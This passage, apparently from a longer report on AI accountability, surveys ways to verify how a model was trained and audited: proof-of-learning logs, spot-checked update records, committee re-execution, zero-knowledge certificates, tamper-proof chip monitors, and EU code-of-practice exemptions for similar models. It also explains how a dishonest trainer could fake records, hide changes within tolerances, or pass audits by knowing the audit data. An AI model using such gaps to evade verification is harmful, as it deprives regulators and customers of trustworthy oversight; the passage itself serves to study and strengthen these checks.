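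Cebere and colleagues found no violations in several other libraries, including those from Google and OpenDP. They stress that a clean result covers only the data and program paths they tried. They also stopped at the first mistake in each implementation, so they may have undercounted the mistakes. They recommend building private programs from parts that experts have vetted, though this often means rewriting existing systems.

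Other guarantees may well fare worse than differential privacy, which has an exact definition and auditors who can measure leakage. Few guarantees about AI behaviour have a comparable way to expose a contradiction. Similar errors occur, as in the printed HC-RLHF algorithm.

### Records of a training run

Correct training code doesn't help if it didn't produce the model in use. A regulator could check where the model came from by repeating the training run, but this would be very expensive, and hardware noise would prevent an exact match. Researchers have therefore designed records that a trainer keeps and others can check at lower cost.

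In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that trainers log which examples they use at each step and regularly save the weights. A verifier can then repeat the steps from one saved copy and check whether the result is close to the next. One of their aims was to help developers whose model had been stolen prove that they had trained it. For that purpose, it was enough if faking a record took at least as much work as training the model.

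A regulator needs more, because a developer with something to hide might be willing to pay for a convincing fake. Choi and colleagues therefore ask for a "proof-of-training-data" that exposes, with high probability, any false record that is feasible to compute. One easy way to fake a record is to claim that training started from weights that were already finished. To prevent this, the trainer has to commit in advance to a seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.

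Choi and colleagues also use the fact that a model briefly does unusually well on text it has just trained on. A verifier can test each saved copy on a small sample of the data the trainer claims to have used just before saving it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks are not provably robust and will almost certainly miss a false record that differs from the true one in only a few examples. *Training Witnesses* adds that this kind of test does not reliably detect data the trainer never declared.

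*Training Witnesses* instead records every update. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after the update. A hash, a short code that changes if the data behind it changes, also links each entry to the previous one, so nobody can rewrite an early entry without being noticed. The system then repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to check that the results match the record. If a trainer falsified 300 updates, this check alone would catch at least one of them about 95% of the time, but if the trainer falsified only one, the check would miss it 99% of the time.

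The fast version of this system also relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's machines. The trainer must be unable to copy, alter or imitate the program, which is a strong assumption about a determined trainer who controls those machines.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that pays an outside firm to fine-tune a model. The company first publishes the starting model, the data, the training rules and the seeds. After training, the firm commits to its saved copies of the weights, and a random draw then selects which stretches of training a committee will repeat. Different chips give slightly different results, so the committee has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a dishonest firm could try to hide its changes among them.

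Su and colleagues set the tolerance by measuring how much honest training varied across ten types of chip. They compare gradients, which determine how training would next change the weights, rather than the weights themselves. The check detected every shortcut they tried, such as skipping some of the data. An attacker who stayed within the tolerance failed to change the model's answers as intended, though the same attacker defeated each of three earlier methods at least once. The check requires an honest majority on the committee and isn't designed to catch cheating that leaves the gradients within the normal range.

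| Scheme | What the verifier checks | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Short-term memory of sampled data, and sometimes a few repeated stretches of training | As little as 1.3% of the training computation |
| *Training Witnesses* | About 1% of updates | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory for a model with 2 billion weights |
| Su and colleagues | Randomly chosen stretches of training | 14.3% more computation |

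### Cryptographic certificates

Cryptography could in principle replace these spot checks with a proof that covers every update. A zero-knowledge proof lets somebody prove a statement without revealing the private information behind it, so a developer could prove how it trained a model while keeping the data and weights secret. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a model, because it is long, often random, and builds on its own earlier results. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that needs about 15 minutes of proving for each training step of a small image network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

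Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving how well the finished model scores on test material. The trainer commits to the model before an auditor chooses the material, then proves the score. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, proving the operations the researchers covered took less than a minute. They call this a proof of training, but it certifies only the finished model's results, which could be the same even if the trainer had used different data.

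Buyers therefore need to know what a certificate covers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a particular model gave an answer from proofs that each training update happened as declared. It also describes proofs that training had some property, such as adding the declared amount of noise. As Cebere and colleagues point out, a proof that a program ran as described doesn't show that the program's privacy claim is true. For example, a developer could correctly prove that it had run one of the faulty libraries.

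A certificate can also be mathematically valid but misleading about how a model will behave. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, found that many schemes certify a model's behaviour only on a fixed set of audit data. If the developer knows that data in advance, the model may pass the audit and then behave very differently on fresh data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography was sound, but the certificates assumed too much about the audit data. The remedy is to use test data independent of the model and its training data, as Seldonian safety tests do.

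Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) also propose building verification into the hardware. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, they describe sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the chip's inputs and outputs. This processor could sign statements about a training run, such as how much computation it used, without revealing other details. The case would have to withstand tampering by governments, and Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

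### When a model changes

The safest way to keep an audit valid is to keep using the same model. A developer can publish a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which keeps them secret but prevents the developer from later passing off different weights as the audited ones. Luck and colleagues describe an insurance company that does this and then proves to each customer that the certified model made the decision. The commitment does not cover the instructions and tools around the weights.

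Most developers update their models, and some guarantees are more likely than others to still hold afterward. A differential privacy guarantee holds after any later processing that doesn't use the private data again. If the hospital fine-tunes its model on public textbooks, its patients keep their original guarantee. If it uses the same patients' records again with another private method, the privacy losses add up, so two stages with ε = 2 each give a combined ε of at most 4. If it uses the raw records without protection, the guarantee no longer covers the model.

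A proof about a filter can also remain valid after any change to the component behind it. Audits of a model's behaviour are more easily invalidated, because even ordinary fine-tuning can make a model more harmful, as Fraser and colleagues found.

The check by Su and colleagues confirms that all the weights the company wanted to keep fixed are unchanged. A customer could use it to verify that fine-tuning had changed only a small add-on to the original model. This isn't enough, because the add-on could still affect every answer.

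### Counting one model's audit towards another

Suppose an audit leaves a 5% probability that a model has a serious fault, and that each later update has a 1% chance of introducing such a fault and no chance of removing one. The probability of a serious fault rises to about 6% after one update and 22% after 20. If the chance per update were 10% instead, a single update would raise the probability to 14.5%.

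The audit provides the 5% figure, but no audit of the original model can establish the 1% figure, because that is a claim about the method of updating. A developer could estimate the 1% figure by applying the same kind of update to the audited model many times, with different seeds, and checking each result. To support 1%, the developer would again need about 300 clean results, and may be able to afford that many runs for light fine-tuning but not for training a new frontier model. Chang and colleagues found that models from the same pretraining run have much more similar weaknesses than models from different runs, so an audit is also more informative about a fine-tuned version of the same model than about a newly pretrained successor.

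The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow voluntarily to meet their obligations under the AI Act, lets them reuse the parts of a model's earlier risk assessments that are "still appropriate". The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. It requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and another if certain conditions arise later. Developers also run lighter tests at trigger points, which they may define by time, training computation or changes in what the model can access, and they extend the assessment if the results warrant it.

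The code also makes exceptions for models that resemble one already assessed. Developers normally have to arrange independent external evaluations, but according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, they can claim an exemption if they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if they can't appoint a qualified evaluator. Comparable benchmark results are part of the test for similarity. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers don't have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

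Some exemption of this kind is reasonable, since a full outside evaluation of every minor variant would cost a lot and often reveal little. But comparable benchmark results are weak evidence that two models are equally safe. The copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained scored nearly the same on ordinary examples but very differently on some unusual ones.

Comparing each release with the last model that outside evaluators examined, rather than with the previous release, would make gradual changes easier to notice. If each of 20 releases qualified for an exemption because it resembled the one before, the last could have a 22% chance of a serious fault even though every comparison had looked satisfactory. A developer could strengthen the case for an exemption with results from repeated runs of the declared update and a verified training record showing that the new model differs from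 the audited one only by that update.
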